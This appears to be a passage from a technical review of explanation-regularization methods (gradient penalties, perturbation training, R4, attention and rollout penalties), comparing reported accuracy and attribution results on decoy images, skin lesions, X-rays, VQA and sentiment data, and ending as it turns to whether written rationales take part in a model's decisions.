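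$$w_{\text{relevant}}=\frac{K}{D+K},\qquad w_{\text{each irrelevant}}=\frac{1}{D+K}.$$

With $K=10$, the relevant feature gets 91% of the total weight when there is one irrelevant feature, but 10% when there are 90. The model can average the noisy copies, and the average of 90 has a noise variance of 1/90, so it predicts the label better than the relevant feature does. In the same way, a model can keep relying on a shortcut that fills half an image despite random noise. Stronger perturbations help, but the worst one also gets harder to find as the number of features grows. A gradient penalty doesn't have this problem in a linear model, because it shrinks each irrelevant weight directly. The researchers therefore also tried the two methods together.

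### Decoys, leaves and skin lesions

All the methods did equally well on the original Decoy MNIST, so Heo and colleagues built a harder version. Half of each picture shows the digit, and the other half is a decoy whose colour reveals the label. The two halves swap places at random, and in the test images the decoy indicates a wrong label. The second data set contains photographs of healthy and diseased plant leaves. Models had learned to use the nutrient solution in the background of these photographs, and Heo and colleagues replaced the background with a constant value for the test. The third data set, ISIC, contains images of skin lesions. About half of the non-cancerous images include a coloured patch, and none of the cancerous ones do.

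The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any group. The groups are the ten digits, the two leaf labels, and, for ISIC, cancerous lesions and non-cancerous lesions with and without a patch. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Training | Harder Decoy MNIST | Leaves | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.1 / 10.5 | 71.3 / 54.8 | 77.3 / 55.9 |
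| Gradient penalty | 72.5 / 46.2 | 72.4 / 68.2 | 76.4 / 60.2 |
| Adversarial perturbations | 67.6 / 51.4 | 79.8 / 78.5 | 78.7 / 64.4 |
| Both | 96.9 / 95.8 | 79.4 / 76.7 | 79.6 / 67.5 |

The gradient penalty clearly changed reliance on the decoys but left a large gap. Combining it with perturbations closed the gap. Perturbation size mattered much as it does in the cubic example. When the researchers cut the maximum perturbation from 3 to 0.1, the combined method fell to 58.5% on average and 30.0% on the worst digit. On the leaves, adding the gradient penalty to the perturbations didn't help.

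In the networks trained on the decoys with the gradient penalty, the typical gradient on the decoy half was only 0.0023, but the gradient on the digit half was small too, and the ratio between them was 0.26. With interval training, the decoy gradient was 6.7 and the ratio was 0.05. Judged only by the size of the decoy gradient, the penalised network would seem far less reliant on the decoy than the interval-trained one, but their worst-group accuracies were about the same, at 46.2% and 47.6%. Heo and colleagues think the penalty smoothed the network so much that it read the digits poorly, so some of its errors may not come from the decoy.

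A developer should expect worse performance than the decoy results show, for two reasons. The researchers chose their settings on validation images that also had misleading decoys, and a developer without such images can't tune a penalty this way. The gradient penalty is also sensitive to tuning. In a separate sweep over its strength, average accuracy ranged from 39.2% to 64.1%, below the 72.5% in the main results.

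On the skin images, accuracy on patch-free non-cancerous lesions rose from 55.9% to 67.1% with the gradient penalty, but accuracy on cancerous ones fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. The share of missed cancers therefore rose from about one in five to more than one in three. The results varied widely over three runs (standard deviations of 6.6 and 11.3 points on the cancerous images), so the exact size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain.

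Some of that drop may have been unavoidable. A network that treats the patch as a sign of a harmless lesion will tend to treat its absence as a sign of cancer, which is right for every cancerous image. Removing the shortcut removes those accidental correct answers. But if the network had also learned to read lesions better, its average accuracy over the two patch-free groups should have risen. That average was 67.8% with plain training, 65.2% with the gradient penalty and 70.0% with the combined method. The gradient penalty seems mostly to have moved errors from harmless lesions to cancers.

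Heo and colleagues also measured reliance on the patch directly for some of the perturbation methods, by painting over it in non-cancerous images. Accuracy on those images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% after adversarial training and from 98.5% to 81.6% after interval training. It still fell by 17 points when interval training was combined with the gradient penalty. These numbers also vary a lot between runs, but they suggest that all three networks kept using the patch even though their worst-group accuracy had improved.

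### Penalising the worst gradient nearby

Two of Heo's co-authors, Wicker and Piratla, returned to the problem with Ghitu in 2025. Their method in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, called R4 for "robustly right for the right reasons", keeps the gradient penalty but applies it to a neighbourhood of each training input:

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|<\epsilon}\big\|m\odot\nabla_xf(x+m\odot\xi)\big\|.$$

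In the cubic example the gradient at $x_2=0$ is zero, but at 0.1 it is already 3.24 and at 0.5 it is 9. A neighbourhood of radius 0.1 is therefore enough to produce a training signal, while the perturbation method barely reacted at that radius. If the largest masked gradient anywhere in the neighbourhood is $\delta^*$, then no change of the masked features within it can move the output by more than $\delta^*\epsilon$, because the change in output is the gradient added up along the way. (The paper proves a looser bound with an extra term for curvature. Its proof assumes that a small gradient implies a small second derivative, which is false in general, but the simpler bound doesn't need that.)

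This maximum also can't be computed exactly for large networks, so three variants approximate it. One samples random points and takes the worst gradient it finds, another searches for a bad point step by step, and the third uses interval bounds. The sampling and search variants can miss the worst point. The interval variant overestimates the maximum, so a low value guarantees that the true maximum is low. The published formulas for all three compare the gradient at the nearby point with the gradient at the original input. That difference is zero for any linear model, however much it relies on the shortcut, so the loss must also include the size of the original gradient.

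The experiments include Decoy MNIST, a set of digit images with a small patch in the corner, and Decoy DERM, a set of skin images with a similar patch. The table again gives average and worst-group accuracy.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | ISIC | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 63.9 / 22.4 | 50.3 / 48.4 | 82.0 / 51.7 | 70.8 / 52.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 92.2 / 85.4 | 68.4 / 68.3 | 72.5 / 63.0 | 74.5 / 64.8 |
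| Interval perturbations and gradient penalty | 93.1 / 88.1 | 70.2 / 70.1 | 83.3 / 70.9 | 76.5 / 76.0 |
| R4, search | 93.5 / 89.5 | 72.3 / 70.5 | 85.7 / 66.7 | 79.6 / 79.2 |
| R4, interval bounds | 97.0 / 94.7 | 78.2 / 78.1 | 85.4 / 71.5 | 82.7 / 82.3 |

The interval version of R4 did best on most of these measures. The sampling version did better on ISIC, at 87.3% and 78.2%, but its average on the leaves was lower than that of plain training. The interval version's accuracy dropped quickly when the researchers changed the number of layers, and they didn't apply it to their largest networks.

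They also tried a text task, Decoy IMDB, using the pretrained language model BERT. In the training set, they put the word "spielberg" at the start of every positive film review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. In the test reviews, they inserted one of the two words at random. Words can't change by small amounts, so R4 replaces the shortcut words with others from a list of known shortcuts and penalises gradients on their embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model. With plain training, the model was no better than chance, with 50.0% accuracy on average and 0.1% on the worst group. The original gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy to 64.7%, and the search version of R4 raised it to 83.0%. These figures had standard deviations of 19.7 and 12.3 points, so their ranking could change with more runs. Average accuracy, 71.4% and 86.8% respectively, varied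 much less.

The scores in this table aren't comparable with those of Heo and colleagues. The decoy fills half the picture in one paper's version of Decoy MNIST and a small corner in the other's, and the test decoys point to a wrong label in one version but are random in the other. The networks also differ on both ISIC and Decoy MNIST. Both papers test interval perturbations with the gradient penalty, which reach a worst-group accuracy on Decoy MNIST of 95.0% in the first paper and 88.1% in the second, although the second task looks easier.

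*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* reports a side result that matters for every gradient penalty. On its version of Decoy MNIST, reducing the share of training images with masks while keeping weight decay fixed hardly changed worst-group accuracy under the older methods, whereas changing the weight decay made a large difference. The researchers suspect that weight decay accounts for much of the improvement in earlier results, or is at least indispensable to it. That fits the smoothness argument, but weight decay can't be the full explanation, since Ross and colleagues removed the shortcut on Decoy MNIST with very weak weight decay. Still, anyone who credits a mask with an improvement should compare against a model with the same weight decay and no mask.

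Better optimisation doesn't remove the dependence on good masks. R4 worked well with masks that were too small but badly with masks that were too large, which also suppress relevant features. The paper also warns that when data contain several shortcuts, suppressing some can make a model rely more on the others.

### Same predictions, different attributions

The cubic model has the right gradients at the data points but behaves wrongly between them. Attributions can also differ between two models that give the same predictions for every possible input. According to *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), this can happen when the attributions are gradients of a classifier's logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, so two networks can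 produce identical probabilities while the gradients of their individual scores differ arbitrarily.

The gradients of the loss, and of the summed log probabilities that Ross and colleagues used, don't have this freedom, because they depend on the scores only through the probabilities. Penalising the gradient of a raw class score instead gives training another way to lower the penalty without changing any prediction. This is a good reason to penalise the gradient of the log probabilities, or of the margin between two classes, but neither choice helps with flat spots, which are a real property of the probabilities at the training points.

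Other attribution methods have a similar problem. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared a pair of digit classifiers that gave identical outputs and differed only in how their pixel values were encoded. Plain gradients gave the same map for both. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave different maps. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input, also gave different maps when the baseline was zero.

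Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately alter a gradient attribution without changing the prediction. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* cites this work as a reason to distrust training signals based on the gradient at a single point. During explanation regularization, gradient descent can also alter the attribution while leaving the prediction the same, even though nobody intends to deceive.

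### Checking reliance by changing the input

A low penalty, or a map that looks right, is therefore poor evidence about reliance. A better test is to change the feature and check whether the answer changes. Reading the input is not enough because, as Fel and colleagues point out, an outside reader can see that a résumé mentions gender but not whether the score depends on it.

Changing only one feature of a real image is hard. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) does it with an image generator. The researchers trained models to detect fluid around the lungs on data in which the diagnosis was correlated with the view from which the X-ray was taken. They then generated versions of the scans with the other view and recorded how often the models' diagnosis changed. Under the strongest bias, adding such edited scans to the training data lowered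 the change rate from 0.593 to 0.115, near the level of a model trained without the bias. Duplicating the rare combinations of view and diagnosis didn't achieve this, and neither did ordinary cropping and rotation. The test doesn't need a separate set of unbiased scans, which hospitals often lack, but it depends on the quality of the edits. If the generator also altered signs of disease, a sound model would look reliant on the view.

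Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, build interventions into the penalty. They want an image classifier to use the same parts of an object after someone flips or rotates the picture. Earlier methods pushed the gradient-based maps for the original and transformed pictures to agree, but Jiao and colleagues object that the maps can agree while the model uses different evidence. Their method keeps or removes regions of the image, records how the output responds, and trains the model so that the corresponding regions matter in the transformed picture.

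On a vision transformer, the overlap between the important regions before and after flipping rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy fell by 0.28 points. Removing the highest-scoring regions also suppressed the prediction much faster than before, but that test is close to what the model was trained on. Accuracy on transformed images is a more independent test, and it rose by an average of only 0.55 points for one convolutional network and 0.33 for another, with slight losses on some transformations. The improvement also depended on the attribution method. With the guided attribution used in training, the highest-scoring point fell on the object in 89.1% of images, up from 82.4%. With a non-guided attribution, which the penalty did not use, the share fell from 86.6% to 86.4%.

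Dembinsky and colleagues ran the most direct test of gradient penalties by intervention. They showed each trained network either the clothing alone or the shortcut alone from their clothing pictures with added shortcuts. They then subtracted accuracy on the shortcut-only images from accuracy on the clothing-only images, so a positive difference means the network relies more on the clothing than on the shortcut. Training on clothing-only images raised this difference, while the gradient penalties changed behaviour less, and less consistently.

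Their average accuracy gains include settings where the shortcut was only weakly correlated with the label, so there was little reliance to remove. The gains were clearest where the correlation was strong. Gradient penalties also compared better when the shortcut was a colour cast over the whole picture, since cutting out the background doesn't remove a colour that also covers the clothing. Unlike Heo and colleagues, they found no reliable benefit from combining changed inputs with gradient penalties. However, they did not tune the two jointly, and their changed inputs removed the background instead of searching for the worst perturbation of it.

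## What changes when a model's highlights are trained to match human ones?

For text, researchers often penalise attention weights instead of input gradients. Each layer of a transformer updates each word's vector with a weighted average of information from the whole text. The attention weights in that average are positive and sum to 1, so they are easy to display as highlights. BERT-family classifiers add a summary position before the text and use only that position's vector after the last layer to classify the text. Researchers can therefore penalise differences between the last layer's attention from the summary position and the words a person highlighted.

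Such a penalty counts as mechanism-targeted because the attention weights help compute the answer, though they are only one step in a long computation. By the last layer, the vector at each word's position already contains information from other words, so attention to that position doesn't necessarily mean the model relies on that word.

### Attention penalties and shifted test sets

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, trained BERT to decide whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The annotators of their data had highlighted words and written a short reason for each label. Suppose the premise describes a dog swimming and the hypothesis a dog sleeping, and the annotator wrote that a dog cannot sleep while it swims. The method then marks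 "dog" and the verb in each sentence. With $e_i=1$ for a marked word and 0 for any other, the target for the attention weights is

$$d_i=\frac{e_i}{\sum_k e_k},$$

so each of the four marked words should get a quarter of the attention and all other words none. The full loss is

$$L=L_{\text{ans}}+\frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_i\,(a_{hi}-d_i)^2,$$

where $a_{hi}$ is the weight that attention head $h$ gives to word $i$. Each layer of BERT has 12 heads with separate weights. The best results came from penalising only three of them, which the researchers chose by trying the penalty on each head in turn.

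Over 25 runs, average accuracy on test pairs from the same source rose from 89.77% to 90.17%. On SNLI-hard, a subset that a model misclassified when it saw only the hypothesis, accuracy rose from 79.36% to 80.15%. It rose by 0.8 to 0.9 points on pairs from other kinds of text. On HANS, where common rules of thumb about syntax fail, it rose from 56.83% to 58.42%, but this gain was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Accuracy fell slightly on ANLI, a deliberately difficult set.

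*ER-Test* reports much larger gains. The researchers trained BigBird, a transformer for long texts, on SST, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. They then tested it on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and full-length film reviews (Movies). An attention penalty raised accuracy on Movies from 89.83% to 96.17%, and a penalty on input-times-gradient, which multiplies each input value by its gradient, raised it to 95.50%. Accuracy on SST itself hardly changed.

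These averages come from only three runs per method. The plain model's accuracy on Movies had a standard deviation of 6.79 points, so one bad run could account for much of the difference. The amount of highlighting also had no clear effect, though more highlights should generally have helped if the model were learning from what people highlighted. When the researchers chose examples by their low attribution scores, highlights for 5% of the training data gave 96.50% accuracy on Movies, 15% gave 95.33%, 50% gave 93.50% and the full set gave 95.50%.

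The paper also estimates that 30 minutes of highlighting helps about as much as 24 hours of labelling new examples. By its timings, highlights on 16 examples helped as much as 615 new labels. On IMDb film reviews, though, neither made a difference to accuracy, which was 87.8% with the highlights, 87.6% with the labels and 88.0% with no extra annotation.

Neither paper shows that its models rely more on the highlighted words. Stacey and colleagues found that attention shifted from punctuation towards nouns and verbs, but they had trained the attention to match human highlights.

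### Attributions that the penalty did not train

To check whether the model relied on the highlighted words, Ferreira and colleagues used attribution methods that had played no part in training. If a model relies more on those words, any reasonably faithful method should give them higher scores. If the scores change only under the method used in training, the model has probably learned to produce matching highlights without relying more on the words.

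They used the same training sentences as *ER-Test* and the same kind of model, BigBird-RoBERTa, with 15 runs per method. One model used top-layer attention as its guided attribution, a second used input-times-gradient, and a third used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers. Two other methods, ALTI and DecompX, were too slow for training and served only as checks. Both measure how much each input word contributes to the final vector, using the sizes of the vectors as well as the attention weights. DecompX also accounts for the parts of each layer outside attention, and one version includes the classification head, the last step that turns the vector into an answer.

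Top-layer attention is a local attribution method because it describes a single layer. The others are global methods, which cover most or all of the computation from input to output.

The table gives each method's agreement with the human highlights on SST validation sentences, measured as AUC times 100. This is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen highlighted word scores higher than a randomly chosen other word, so random scoring would give 50. Bold marks the guided attribution. Joint training adds the explanation loss to the answer loss as usual, while constrained training forces the explanation loss close to its lowest achievable value.

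| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX with head | DecompX without head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| Joint, attention | **78.6** | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 57.8 |
| Joint, rollout | 37.0 | **28.7** | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| Joint, input × gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | **53.8** | 61.7 | 58.0 | 57.6 |
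| Constrained, attention | **87.6** | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Constrained, rollout | 63.2 | **89.1** | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 81.3 |
| Constrained, input × gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | **81.5** | 74.8 | 61.3 | 64.8 |

Joint training on attention raised top-layer attention's agreement with human highlights from 35.6 to 78.6, but agreement for DecompX with the head barely changed, from 58.5 to 58.4. Agreement for rollout and input-times-gradient also stayed about the same. Most of the evidence therefore suggests that the model used much the same words as before, though a developer who looked only at the attention maps would think it had learned to rely on the words people highlight.

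ALTI is an exception, since its agreement rose from 59.0 to 64.5. Ferreira and colleagues call this a small effect. It may reflect a real but limited change in how the model mixes information, or it may occur because ALTI itself uses the top layer's attention. Models trained on the attention penalty alone, with no answer loss, provide some support for the second explanation. In those models, ALTI's agreement rose to 78.2, while agreement for DecompX with the head fell to 52.0.

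### How one layer can satisfy the penalty

This can happen even in a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. Suppose that "spielberg" is a shortcut for positive reviews and that the annotator highlighted only "superb". In the first layer, the position of "superb" attends entirely to "spielberg" and copies its information. In the second layer, the summary position attends entirely to the position of "superb". The second-layer attention matches the highlight exactly, but the vector at that position contains information about "spielberg".

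Attention rollout exposes the copying. Each position also keeps its own vector from one layer to the next, so rollout averages each layer's table of attention weights $A$ with the identity matrix $I$, then multiplies the layers together:

$$R=\big(\tfrac12A_2+\tfrac12I\big)\big(\tfrac12A_1+\tfrac12I\big).$$

For the summary position, rollout assigns ½ to the position itself, ¼ to "superb" and ¼ to "spielberg". A penalty on rollout can stop the first layer from copying "spielberg", which reduces that word's score to zero and raises the score of "superb" to ½. The top-layer penalty is already zero, so it does not push the first layer to change.

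Ferreira and colleagues make the same point with derivatives. The gradient of a rollout penalty contains an extra term for the rollout of the layer below, which contains a term for the layer below that, and so on down to the input. The gradient of a top-layer penalty can also reach the lower layers, because their output affects the top layer's attention, but the penalty doesn't require those layers to stop mixing in information from other words. When the researchers measured agreement layer by layer, they found that the attention penalty had changed only the top layer.

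The effect of penalising one layer may not always stay in that layer. Stacey and colleagues penalised only the last layer, but the share of attention on the premise in the layer below rose from 31.1% to 54.2%. This figure measures attention to the whole sentence rather than to the highlighted words, so it doesn't contradict the result of Ferreira and colleagues.

Rollout can also mislead because it ignores the size of the vectors, so a word could get a high score while contributing almost nothing. DecompX does take size into account, so it is important that it also changed under constrained rollout.

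### Forcing the explanation loss down

Under joint training, the two global penalties barely improved even the attributions they guided. The rollout loss ended at 0.064, although training on that loss alone brought it down to 0.032. Ferreira and colleagues had chosen $\lambda$ from 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 by the lowest answer loss, a criterion that favours models that leave the explanation loss high if lowering it reduces accuracy. When they raised $\lambda$ as far as 100, the explanation loss fell to its minimum, but the answer loss rose, more for rollout than for top-layer attention.

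They then turned the explanation loss into a constraint:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathcal L_{\text{expl}}(\theta)\leq b,$$

with $b$ close to the lowest explanation loss they could reach. In practice, training adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes, so the penalty gets stronger for as long as the explanation loss stays above $b$.

Constraining top-layer attention raised its agreement with the highlights further, to 87.6, but DecompX still did not improve. Constraining rollout raised DecompX without the head from 57.5 to 81.3, and the other non-guided methods also rose. The improvement carried over only partly to new text. On 50 Yelp reviews that Ferreira and colleagues annotated with the help of a language model, the same DecompX score rose from 60.3 to 67.9.

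So a penalty on highlights can change which words a model uses, if it covers all the layers and training enforces it strictly. But the models became less accurate. The next table gives macro F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores) as a percentage, with the standard deviation over runs. Only the first column uses data from the same source as the training data.

| Training | SST | Movies | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon |
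|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 94.4 ± 0.5 | 91.0 ± 4.4 | 94.4 ± 1.0 | 91.2 ± 1.6 | 83.9 ± 0.9 |
| Joint, attention | 94.3 ± 0.7 | 93.1 ± 2.4 | 95.1 ± 0.4 | 91.9 ± 1.1 | 84.1 ± 0.6 |
| Joint, rollout | 94.1 ± 0.8 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 94.8 ± 0.7 | 91.9 ± 1.0 | 84.2 ± 0.5 |
| Joint, input × gradient | 94.1 ± 0.6 | 91.1 ± 3.4 | 94.7 ± 0.5 | 91.3 ± 1.4 | 84.3 ± 0.9 |
| Constrained, attention | 94.5 ± 0.5 | 90.6 ± 4.8 | 94.5 ± 1.3 | 90.7 ± 2.2 | 83.4 ± 1.1 |
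| Constrained, rollout | 91.1 ± 0.8 | 89.6 ± 2.7 | 92.4 ± 0.8 | 89.2 ± 0.9 | 81.4 ± 0.8 |
| Constrained, input × gradient | 91.6 ± 1.5 | 75.8 ± 15.1 | 89.0 ± 6.2 | 83.4 ± 7.6 | 80.0 ± 2.6 |

Constrained rollout lowered F1 on every test set, and the largest drop, 3.3 points, was on SST itself. Constrained input-times-gradient lowered F1 on Movies much more, from 91.0 to 75.8. Relying on highlighted words probably hurts F1 less than that drop suggests, because the training was unstable. Only about one run in three brought both losses down, so the researchers had to train extra models to get 15 usable ones.

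### Better accuracy without more reliance

Joint training on attention improved the average score on all four shifted test sets, although the model's reliance on the highlighted words, as measured by DecompX, did not increase. The improvements are small. With 15 runs per method, the 2.1-point gain on Movies is about 1.6 standard errors and the 0.7-point gain on Yelp is about 2.4, so the Yelp gain is somewhat better supported.

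These gains are also much smaller than those in *ER-Test*, even though the training data and the kind of model were the same. In *ER-Test*, a joint penalty on input-times-gradient raised accuracy on Movies by 5.7 points. With 15 runs, Ferreira and colleagues found a gain of 0.1 points in F1, which should be close to accuracy on this evenly balanced test set. They attribute much of the average improvement from explanation penalties to having fewer runs that generalise badly. A single bad run can greatly change an average over three runs.

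Closer agreement with the highlights didn't improve results either. Constrained training on attention matched the highlights more closely than joint training did, but its F1 was lower than the plain model's on three of the four shifted test sets. The paper's summary nevertheless lists the effect of constrained training on F1 as positive. Across individual runs, agreement with the highlights did not predict F1 on the shifted data, whether the researchers measured agreement on SST or on the shifted reviews.

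It is unclear how far these results generalise, because the experiments cover one task, one training set and one pretrained model. The reviews also contained no planted shortcut that could be removed to see whether the answers changed, as Ross and colleagues did with the grey squares. The evidence about reliance instead comes from other attribution methods, which can be wrong. Ferreira and colleagues tested these methods on the plainly trained model by keeping or deleting the words each method ranked highest, and ALTI and DecompX did best. Neither method was used in the loss, so training did not directly reward distorting their results.

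### Random and irrelevant highlights

If accuracy can improve without the model relying more on the highlighted words, something else about the penalty must be helping. One way to find out is to replace the human highlights with meaningless ones.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, trained models' highlights to match human ones in visual question answering, where a model answers a question about a picture. Such models often learn the most common answer for each type of question and make little use of the picture. The VQA-CPv2 test set exposes this shortcut because its common answers differ from those in training.

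Two existing methods, HINT and SCR, are meant to make the model use the picture. Both use the gradient of an answer's probability to measure how sensitive the answer is to each region. HINT penalises the model when its ranking of the regions differs from a human ranking. SCR penalises it when a region that people consider unimportant affects the correct answer more than an important one, or when the most influential region favours wrong answers. Each had raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points.

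Shrestha and colleagues also trained both methods with inverted importance scores, which mark the regions people ignored as important, and with random scores. The table gives accuracy on the training data and then the test data, averaged over five runs.

| Importance scores | HINT, training / test | SCR, training / test |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain model) | 84.0 / 40.1 | 84.0 / 40.1 |
| Based on human annotation | 73.9 / 48.2 | 75.9 / 49.1 |
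| Inverted | 71.2 / 48.0 | 75.7 / 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 72.0 / 48.1 | 70.0 / 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn at every pass | 71.9 / 48.1 | 69.6 / 49.2 |

The content of the human scores made almost no difference to test accuracy. No two versions of the same method differed significantly, but all differed clearly from the plain model. Redrawing the random scores at every pass through the data worked just as well, so the effect didn't depend on a consistent set of regions.

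Shrestha and colleagues think the penalties work by making the model fit the training answers less well, as the lower training accuracy suggests. A model that has learned the common answers less thoroughly will do better on a test set where those answers are usually wrong. They tested this with a penalty that uses no picture regions and trains the model to give every answer, including the correct one, a score of zero. Applying it to just 1% of the training data raised test accuracy to 48.9%. On VQAv2, a data set where the common answers are the same in training and testing, HINT and SCR with human scores both lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

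The human scores had some effect on the explanations. Among correct answers, the region with the most influence was one of the three most relevant regions in 29.8% of cases for HINT and 19.8% for SCR, both higher than for the versions trained with meaningless scores. But this improvement did not lead to more correct answers.

Poor annotation might explain part of the null result. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) reports that both the training data and the tests in this field include many questions for which the relevant visual information is missing. In the GQA data set, matching objects by position marks an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, but only 2.6 of them match by meaning. If about half of the "relevant" regions are wrong, replacing them with random ones is a smaller change than it seems. However, Shrestha and colleagues used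 a different data set, and noisy annotation doesn't explain why a penalty that uses no annotation did equally well.

Stacey and colleagues ran the same kind of control and got a different result. When they shuffled the attention targets among the words of each sentence, accuracy was 89.50%, compared with 89.77% for the plain model and 90.17% with the real targets. On SNLI-hard, accuracy was 78.84% with the shuffled targets and 79.36% for the plain model. So in this task the improvement depended on which words the targets highlighted, not just on having an extra penalty.

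The researchers suggest that the gains on SNLI-hard may come from more attention to the premise, which got little from the plain model. But in their control, shuffling the targets within each sentence lowered accuracy even though it kept the premise's total share the same. A greater share of attention for the premise therefore can't be enough to produce the gains.

On VQA-CPv2, anything that weakens the link between question type and answer raises the score, so a gain from a meaningless penalty can be mistaken for learning from the highlights. A poor fit to the training data doesn't raise scores on the sentence-pair tests in the same way. Researchers therefore need to compare human highlights with meaningless ones before crediting the human ones for a gain on a shifted test set. This comparison can show that the human highlights carried useful information, but not that the trained model bases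 its answers on the highlighted words. Testing that still requires non-guided attributions or changes to the input.

Removing highlighted words is one such change, but its effect needs to be compared with the effect on the model before the penalty was added. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) trained attention on human highlights, which improved agreement with the highlights while F1 stayed stable. Removing the words with the most attention lowered performance by 0.417 on the paper's measure. This suggests that the model uses those words, but a model trained without the penalty may well depend on the most offensive words in a post too.

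### X-rays where the map and the accuracy disagree

The same gap between explanation and accuracy appears in medical imaging, but in the opposite direction. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) built two X-ray tasks with strong shortcuts. In one, the network had to detect an enlarged heart, and the diagnosis correlated with the hospital data set the scan came from. In the other, it had to detect pneumonia, and the diagnosis correlated with the direction the X-ray was taken from. Both correlations were reversed in the test data.

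For the pneumonia scans, the masks were boxes around the signs of disease. For the heart scans, the researchers used a circle that excluded the edges of the image, because networks had often used the patients' shoulders. They compared several ways to make a network ignore everything outside the mask:

- The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.
- GradMask, which penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores.
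- ActDiff, which shuffles the pixels outside the mask and penalises any change this causes in the network's internal activations.
- Plain training on images with the outside pixels shuffled.

The table shows the AUC on the shifted test set, followed by the overlap between the mask and the pixels with the largest input gradients (1 is a perfect match). All figures are averages over ten runs.

| Training | Enlarged heart | Pneumonia |
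|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.10 |
| Shuffled outside pixels | 0.77 / 0.38 | 0.56 / 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 / 0.57 | 0.49 / 0.17 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 / 0.38 | 0.21 / 0.11 |

On pneumonia, ActDiff had the best AUC in the table, but its maps overlapped slightly less with the disease than the plain network's. GradMask's maps overlapped the most, but its AUC was no better than guessing. On the heart scans, training on shuffled images gave the highest AUC but did not improve the maps. Occlusion maps, which record how the output changes when part of the image is blanked out, showed a similar mismatch, so it is not caused only by using gradients to make the maps.

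Viviano and colleagues also created a simple synthetic task, in which the network counted crosses while a box in one corner revealed the answer. In that task, better maps did come with better accuracy. A mask can exclude a box in the corner, but the direction of an X-ray changes how both the lungs and the shoulders look, so part of that shortcut lies inside the mask. The researchers add that a network can learn to detect a pattern inside the mask and then respond to the same pattern outside it, so its map may look wrong even if it has learned the right feature.

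These data sets were small and the shifts severe, and the researchers caution against concluding that maps and accuracy are unrelated in general. The masks also hurt performance when there was no shortcut to remove. On pneumonia scans with no correlation between view and diagnosis, ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60.

### Are human highlights the right target?

The loss of accuracy under constrained rollout may mean that a model needs more than the highlighted words. A person who marks "superb" gives a good reason for calling a review positive but doesn't claim that every other word is irrelevant. Unlike the masks of Ross and colleagues, the attention target treats every unmarked word as irrelevant by setting its weight to zero. The highlights for the SST sentences also came from a heuristic, so part of what Ferreira and colleagues call human agreement is agreement with that heuristic.

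In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) studied whether the most informative highlights are also the most useful to a classifier. Sufficiency, a common measure of informativeness, compares a model's prediction from the highlighted words alone with its prediction from the full text. They found that highly informative highlights are not likely to help the model classify the text correctly. Sufficiency also reflects the influence of the surrounding words, which can interfere with the highlighted ones. A highlight can therefore score well because the rest of the text misleads the model, so a high score is weak evidence that training on the highlight will help.

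Loosening the target did not reliably help. *ER-Test* included a ranking loss that only requires every highlighted word to score higher than every other word, so the model can still use unmarked words and weigh the marked ones differently. On Movies, this loss gave 95.50% when applied to attention but 84.50% when applied to input-times-gradient, compared with 89.83% for the plain model. The input-times-gradient result also varied by about 10 points between runs.

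*ER-Test* also replaced the individual highlights with a general list of sentiment words, which were marked wherever they appeared. With input-times-gradient and the mean absolute error, accuracy on Movies was 95.83% with the word list and 95.50% with individual highlights. On pairs of IMDb reviews in which small edits reverse the meaning, the model classified both versions correctly in 83.5% of cases with the list and 81.5% with the highlights. Any gains these models made therefore did not require a person to highlight each sentence. The individual highlights did better on artificial sentences written to test specific skills, such as handling negation and typing errors. Three of the models trained on individual highlights failed less often on these sentences than the plain model, compared with only one trained on the word list.

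## Does a written rationale take part in the decision it explains?

A model can write its rationale before or after the answer. A rationale written afterwards resembles the display in the pneumonia example, while one written first may be a step the model needs. Language models produce text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and each token can depend only on what comes before it. With $z$ for the question, $t$ for the rationale and $y$ for the answer, there are three common arrangements:

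- The model answers and then writes the rationale, with probability $p(y\mid z)\,p(t\mid z,y)$. Editing the rationale can't change the answer, because the answer is already there.
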